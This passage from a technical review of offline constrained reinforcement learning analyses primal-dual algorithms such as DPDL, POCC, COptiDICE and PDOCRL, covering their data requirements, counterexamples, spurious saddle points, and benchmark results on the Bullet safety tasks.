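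To avoid any violation, DPDL uses a slightly tighter limit. This requires Slater's condition with a known margin, and the data must also cover the policy that has this margin, so they have to cover two policies. Chen and colleagues show that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation without Slater's condition. They also give a version that needs the same order of data without knowing $C^*$, and a version for a single long trajectory, which multiplies the data requirement by the square of the behavior policy's mixing time.

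### Linear problems

Tabular methods are of little use when almost every state is new, so later methods assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state-action pair, a setting called a linear MDP. Expected reward, expected cost and the flow into each state then depend on an occupancy measure only through its average feature vector, which has $d$ entries regardless of the number of states.

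*Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues, 2023) used this to solve problems without cost limits under partial coverage. Its key contribution was a change of variables that gives low-variance gradient estimates from the recorded transitions alone. However, after every change to the feature vector, an inner loop has to find the matching value function, and every step of both loops uses up another record, so the data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

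Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, removed the inner loop and added cost limits. They allow only feature vectors of the form $\frac1n\sum_k c_k\,\varphi(s_k,a_k)$, where $\varphi(s_k,a_k)$ are the features of record $k$ and every coefficient lies between $-C^*$ and $C^*$. Applying the same coefficients to the recorded next states estimates the next-state distribution under the corresponding occupancy measure. At most $d$ well-chosen records can express every allowed vector, so one error bound covers them all, and every step can reuse the whole data set. The value player then only minimizes a linear function over a ball, which has a closed-form solution.

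Measured in total discounted reward, as in the bounds for PDCA and DPDL, the result requires on the order of

$$\frac{(C^*)^2\,d^3}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

records, where $\varphi$ without arguments is again the Slater margin. The returned mixture is then within $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward and of every limit. Meeting the limits exactly again takes a tighter target and a second covered policy.

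The more general bound is weaker on tabular problems. A table is a linear MDP with one feature per state-action pair, so the problem with 50 states and four actions has $d=200$, and the linear bound contains $d^3$, or 8 million, where DPDL's bound has 51. The linear bound also contains the square of $C^*$. It is useful when a few features describe a very large problem and those features are known in advance.

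### POCC and the need for the data distribution

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, moved from linear features to general function classes. Their algorithm, which later work calls POCC, also handles convex CMDPs, in which the objective can be a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, such as a bonus for visiting many different states. The algorithm's error shrinks as $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$ with $n$ records, which Zhang and colleagues report improves on earlier results by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

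According to the comparison by Ko and colleagues, POCC makes two demands that limit its use. It needs an auxiliary function class with a matching member for every weight function under consideration, including the bad ones. It also needs to know the data distribution $d^D$, because a density ratio alone does not determine a policy. The policy that belongs to $w$ takes each action in proportion to its reweighted share of the data,

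$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a),$$

with the probabilities in each state scaled to add up to 1.

In the three-action example, the optimal ratios are 0.833 for A and 1.25 for B. Multiplying them by the data shares of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the correct policy, half A and half B. Normalizing the ratios alone gives 40% A and 60% B, with a cost of 0.34, which is over the limit of 0.3. In this example, counting the records gives the data shares $d^D$. On a robot with continuous actions, each state-action pair occurs about once, so estimating $d^D$ is as hard as any other part of the problem.

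### How cloning from a correct ratio can fail

COptiDICE gets by without $d^D$ by cloning the recorded actions with $w$ as the weights. Ko and colleagues prove that this step can fail even when the ratio is good (Proposition 1). Their example has one step and two equally likely states, which we can call the idle state and the paying state, with two actions in each. The reward is 1 for action 1 in the paying state and 0 otherwise. The data contain all four state-action pairs in equal proportions. The policy class has only two members:

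- The good policy takes action 1 with probability 7/8 in the idle state and always in the paying state, so its reward is 1/2.
- The bad policy takes action 1 with probability 1/8 in the idle state and 1/7 in the paying state, so its reward is 1/14.

The learned ratio puts nearly all of the idle state's weight on action 0 and all of the paying state's weight on action 1. It is an exact density ratio of an optimal policy, because actions in the idle state make no difference. But that policy is not in the policy class, so cloning can only approximate it. Each record of action 0 in the idle state favors the bad policy, and each record of action 1 in the paying state favors the good one by almost exactly the same amount. With infinite data, cloning selects the good policy by a tiny margin. With a finite log, it selects the bad policy whenever there are more of these idle-state records than paying-state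 records.

The probability of this is at least 1/4 for every number of records $n$, because the learned ratio in the example changes with $n$ so that the margin shrinks as $1/n$. The probability is 47% with 100 records and approaches 50% as $n$ grows.

The example depends on a policy class in which the action choice in one state constrains the choice in the other. A class that could choose actions separately in each state would clone action 1 in the rewarding state, where action 0 has zero weight. Neural networks share parameters between states, so they can also have to compromise between states, but the proposition does not show how often this happens or how severe it is. It does rule out a general guarantee for weighted cloning that assumes only a good ratio and a class containing an optimal policy.

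### PDOCRL: a second copy of the occupancy measure

PDOCRL (Ko et al., 2025, revised 2026) avoids the extraction step by making the policy one of the variables. Ko et al. write constraints as auxiliary rewards that must reach a threshold. The construction below uses costs instead.

The occupancy measure $\mu$ has two jobs in the linear program. It provides the weights for averages over the records, and the policy comes from it at the end. PDOCRL introduces a copy $\nu$, adds the constraint $\nu=\mu$, and gives each variable one job. The first copy determines reward, cost and where the transitions lead. The second has to match the resulting flow into each state:

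$$\sum_a\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

This equation fixes how much weight $\nu$ puts on each state and leaves free only the split among actions, which is a policy $\pi$. Setting $\nu(s,a)$ to $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the right-hand side therefore satisfies the flow equation, so the multipliers $\nu(s)$ that COptiDICE attaches to it are unnecessary.

The constraint $\nu=\mu$ still needs a multiplier for each state-action pair, which turns out to act as a value function $Q(s,a)$. Writing $\mu=w\,d^D$ gives

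$$L(w,\pi;Q,\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\,Q(s_0,\pi)+\mathbb E_D\Big[w(s,a)\big(r-\lambda c+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a)\big)\Big]+\lambda\hat c,$$

where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions, $s_0$ is the starting state and $\hat c=(1-\gamma)\tau$ is the limit per step. The algorithm raises $L$ over $w$ and $\pi$ and lowers it over $Q$ and $\lambda$. Replacing the expectation with an average over the log gives an unbiased estimate, and $d^D$ appears nowhere else. $Q$ enters linearly, so lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel, unlike in the neural version of COptiDICE.

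Gabbianelli and colleagues introduced this form of the Lagrangian for linear MDPs. $L$ equals the true Lagrangian of $\pi$, up to the scaling by $1-\gamma$, if either $w$ is the true density ratio of $\pi$ or $Q$ is the true value function of $\pi$ for the reward $r-\lambda c$. Only one of the two needs to be correct, and the other can be arbitrary.

### The four players

PDOCRL treats the search for a saddle point as a game with four players. The budget for the multipliers is $1+1/\varphi$, as in PDCA.

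| Player | Direction | Routine | Must be able to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $w$ | Raises $L$ | No-regret linear optimization, such as projected gradient ascent | The density ratio of an optimal policy |
| Policy $\pi$ | Raises $L$ | No-regret policy optimization, as in PDCA, with $Q$ as the score | An optimal policy |
| Value function $Q$ | Lowers $L$ | Exact minimization of a linear function | The value functions of every policy in the class |
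| Multipliers $\lambda$ | Lower $L$ | Exact minimization of a linear function | All multipliers within the budget |

In each round, the first two players choose their moves based on past rounds, and the other two respond. The algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. Unlike PDCA and WSAC, the method is oracle-efficient, because none of its routines contains a nested minimization and maximization. Oracle-efficient means efficient given the routines, and with neural networks, minimizing a linear function of $Q$ is still a nonconvex problem in the network's parameters.

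The proof compares the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_t$ of each round. It uses the first property of $L$ for $\pi^*$, whose density ratio the weight player can express, and the second property for $\pi_t$, whose value function the $Q$ player can express. The difference then splits into one regret for each player. The algorithm never needs the density ratio of $\pi_t$ or an estimate of the cost of $\pi_t$.

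### What happens to an action without records

The three-action example shows how the minimization over $Q$ produces pessimism. With one state and one step, and with A and B making up 60% and 40% of the data, the terms of $L$ that contain $Q$ are

$$Q_A\,(\pi_A-0.6\,w_A)+Q_B\,(\pi_B-0.4\,w_B)+Q_C\,\pi_C.$$

The weights can cancel the policy's share for A and B, and the value player then gains nothing by changing $Q_A$ or $Q_B$. No weight can cancel $\pi_C$, because there are no records of C, so the value player's best response is the lowest $Q_C$ in the function class.

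The margin here is 0.2, so the budget is 6, and $r-\lambda c$ ranges from $-6$ to 1. If the class contains all tables with entries in that range, a policy that takes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time has a worst-case value of $-0.06$, compared with 0.6 for the optimal mixture. The fitted reward of 0.9 that caused CBPL's error has no effect here, because no regression assigns a value to C.

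Suppose the game starts with the uniform policy and all weights equal to 1. The value player sets $Q_A=Q_B=1$ and $Q_C=-6$, and one policy step with $\eta=1$ cuts C's share from 33% to 0.05%. The multiplier in that round is 0 because the weighted cost of the records, 0.26, is below the limit of 0.3. The uniform policy's true cost is 0.5, so PDCA's rule would set the multiplier to its maximum. This discrepancy does not matter in PDOCRL because the low value of $Q_C$ already penalizes the policy. Over many rounds, the average policy approaches half A and half B, the only policy with a reward of 0.6 within the limit.

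This protection depends on the function class. Suppose that every function in the class gives C the same value as B. The value player then cannot lower $Q_C$ without lowering $Q_B$, so half A and half C looks exactly as good as half A and half B, even though the first mixture has a true reward of 0.3 and a true cost of 0.5. The theory avoids this by assuming that the class contains every policy's true value function. The minimum over $Q$ and $\lambda$ then never exceeds the policy's true Lagrangian value at its worst multiplier, so no policy can look better than it is.

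### Spurious saddle points

Ko and colleagues show that their formulation needs something like the requirement that $Q$ cover every policy, although COptiDICE's exact program needs only one optimal solution. Even if the classes contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal value function for every multiplier, $L$ can have a saddle point whose policy is bad (Proposition 2).

Their example has $\gamma=1/2$ and a constraint that every policy satisfies. From the start, going left leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Going right leads to a second fork, where left leads to a state that gives a reward of 2 per step forever and right leads to a state that gives no reward. Going left at the start has value 1, and so does going right and then left. The policy class contains the policy that goes left at the start and the policy that goes right twice and earns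 no reward.

Now let the value function be the optimal one, $Q^*$. At the start, $Q^*$ is the same for left and right, because the right route is worth just as much if the agent turns left at the fork. The weights are those of the optimal policy, which never visits the fork, so the worthless policy's mistake there does not affect $L$, and it attains the same value of $L$ as the optimal policy. The value player's class contains only multiples of $Q^*$, and none of them lowers $L$.

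The flaw is in the exact problem, so more data cannot fix it. A richer class of weights would not help either, because at $Q^*$ no weights and no policy can raise $L$ above its present value, so the worthless policy remains a best response. Adding that policy's own value function to the class of value functions does help. This function assigns a value of 0 to going right at the start, which lowers $L$ from 0.5 to 0 and removes the saddle point. Lemma 4 in the paper shows more generally that if the class contains the reward value function of every policy, and also the function that combines it with each cost at the full budget, then every saddle point gives an optimal policy within the limits.

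Another remedy is to penalize divergence from the data, as COptiDICE does, which makes the best weights unique. Ko and colleagues decided against this, noting that PRO-RL, an earlier method for problems without cost limits, uses such a penalty and needs far more data as a result. (They give its requirement as $1/\epsilon^4$ in one place and $1/\epsilon^6$ in another.) They leave open whether an iterative method can work with less than the value functions of all policies.

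### The guarantee and its comparison policy

Theorem 7 assumes Slater's condition with a known margin $\varphi$, the value functions of all policies, the density ratio of an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and weights bounded by a known $C^*$. After enough rounds, with probability $1-\delta$, the mixture $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)J_r(\hat\pi)\ge(1-\gamma)J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon_n,\qquad(1-\gamma)J_{c_i}(\hat\pi)\le\hat c_i+\varepsilon_n,$$

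where the detailed version of the theorem gives

$$\varepsilon_n=O\Big(C^*\Big(\frac1\varphi+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(I\,|W|\,|\Pi|\,|Q|/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

The sum in the inner brackets should probably be a product. The concentration bound behind it assumes that no function in the value class exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the theorem needs functions that combine reward and cost at the full budget, which can be as large as $(2+1/\varphi)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varphi=0.1$, the printed sum is 110 and the corrected factor is 1,200, which means about 120 times as many records. After the correction, the number of records for an error of $\epsilon$ in total discounted reward is of order

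$$\frac{(C^*)^2\log(\cdot)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varphi^2\epsilon^2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one Hong and colleagues proved for PDCA, but its coverage term is the largest density ratio of one optimal policy instead of a root-mean-square ratio for all policies. PDOCRL also does not need PDCA's separate evaluation oracle.

The theorem compares $\hat\pi$ only with an optimal policy, which limits its use in practice. If the log comes from a cautious operator who stayed far below the cost limit, the optimal policy may use actions that the operator never tried. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though the data cover a good safe policy.

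Ko and colleagues prove a stronger result for problems without cost limits. Their unconstrained version, PDORL, does nearly as well as any policy whose density ratio is in the class, with an error of order $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\log(\cdot)/n}$, where $C$ bounds the weights. Among the eight algorithms they compare, PDORL is the only oracle-efficient one that works with partial coverage, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, and does not require knowing the data distribution.

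The three-action example shows why the stronger statement does not carry over. Suppose the comparison policy always takes action A, which has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1. A policy that takes B 60% of the time has a reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.34, which is 0.04 over the limit. At the largest multiplier, 6, the penalty for this violation is 0.24, which lowers the policy's value to exactly 0.4. The saddle-point inequality cannot distinguish this policy from an acceptable one, because the extra reward offsets the penalty. When the comparison policy is optimal, strong duality limits how much extra reward a policy can gain per unit of violation, and the largest multiplier exceeds that limit.

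A larger budget would presumably reduce the problem but require more data, as in PDCA's Theorem 2. The paper does not include such a result for PDOCRL.

### The ablation

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on the eight tasks of the Bullet suite, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged ant robot has to run or circle. They used the data sets from the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with three cost limits and three seeds. They also tested a variant that drops the explicit policy, learns the ratio from the ordinary linear program and then extracts a policy. The table gives normalized reward and cost.

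| Task | PDOCRL | Variant with extraction |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.48 / 0.86 | −1.06 / 2.69 |
| CarRun | 0.80 / 0.11 | −0.59 / 4.63 |
| DroneRun | 0.10 / 0.84 | −0.26 / 0.35 |
| AntRun | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.01 |
| BallCircle | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 2.19 |
| CarCircle | 0.63 / 0.11 | −0.04 / 3.87 |
| DroneCircle | −0.26 / 0.26 | −0.11 / 1.30 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.22 / 1.96 |

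The explicit policy is clearly better on average, and the gap is largest on the ball and car tasks. On the two ant tasks, the variant earned more reward and stayed within the limit.

The variant poorly represents methods that extract a policy. Its average reward is below that of the worst recorded trajectory, while COptiDICE, which also extracts its policy from a ratio, averages 0.55 on these tasks. The variant's objective also lacks a divergence penalty, one of the remedies for spurious saddle points. The ablation therefore shows that this extraction fails, but not how much of COptiDICE's poor performance comes from cloning.

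### Comparison with earlier methods

The other scores come from the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues. Each is an average over the eight tasks.

| Method | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Cloning, safe data | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
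| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PDOCRL was the only method whose average cost met the limit on every task, but it had the lowest average reward. Cloning only the safe trajectories earned a higher reward, 0.52, with an average cost within the limit, so it is the better choice unless safety on every task is essential. PDOCRL earned almost nothing on the two ant tasks and less than the worst recorded trajectory on DroneCircle. A robot that barely moves is safe in these tasks, so the zero costs on the ant tasks are weak evidence that PDOCRL handles constraints well.

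The comparison with CPQ is closer. CPQ's reward was equal or higher on seven of the eight tasks, all except BallRun. PDOCRL's advantage is its lower cost. On DroneRun, for example, CPQ earned a reward of 0.33 at 3.5 times the cost limit, while PDOCRL earned 0.10 at 0.84 times the limit.

PDOCRL's averages also hide some violations. Its normalized cost had a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 1.01 on DroneRun, and a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.82 on BallRun. Because costs cannot be negative, standard deviations this large are possible only if some evaluations exceeded the limit.

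The table's comparison is less reliable because Ko and colleagues did not rerun the baselines. They used different seeds and a higher learning rate for the policy, and according to their appendix, PDOCRL was evaluated on 10 episodes and the baselines on 20. Such details can matter a lot, since Kim and colleagues measured a reward of 0.59 and a cost of only 1.47 for COptiDICE on the same suite. In PDOCRL's favor, its scores come from the final checkpoint with one set of hyperparameters for all tasks, while CORSDICE's come from settings chosen by their test results.

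### Where the code departs from the theorem

The neural version trains all four players by simultaneous gradient steps and returns the last policy instead of the mixture, and Theorem 7 covers neither choice. Two other changes may also contribute to the low rewards.

The first is a cap of 10 on the weights. The benchmark data mix trajectories from many policies, and reproducing a policy that generated 5% of the data requires weights of about 20. Capped weights cannot match that policy's occupancy measure, and the value function penalizes the mismatch just as it penalizes an action missing from the data.

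The second change is that the code averages $Q$ in the term $(1-\gamma)Q(s_0,\pi)$ over all recorded states instead of the starting states, so it optimizes for episodes that begin anywhere in the log. Suppose 5% of the records come from a trap with a cost of 1 per step and no exit. Every policy then appears to have a cost of at least 0.05 per step, including a policy that never enters the trap. If the limit is 0.04, the multiplier keeps rising and the reward loses its influence, even though safe policies exist.
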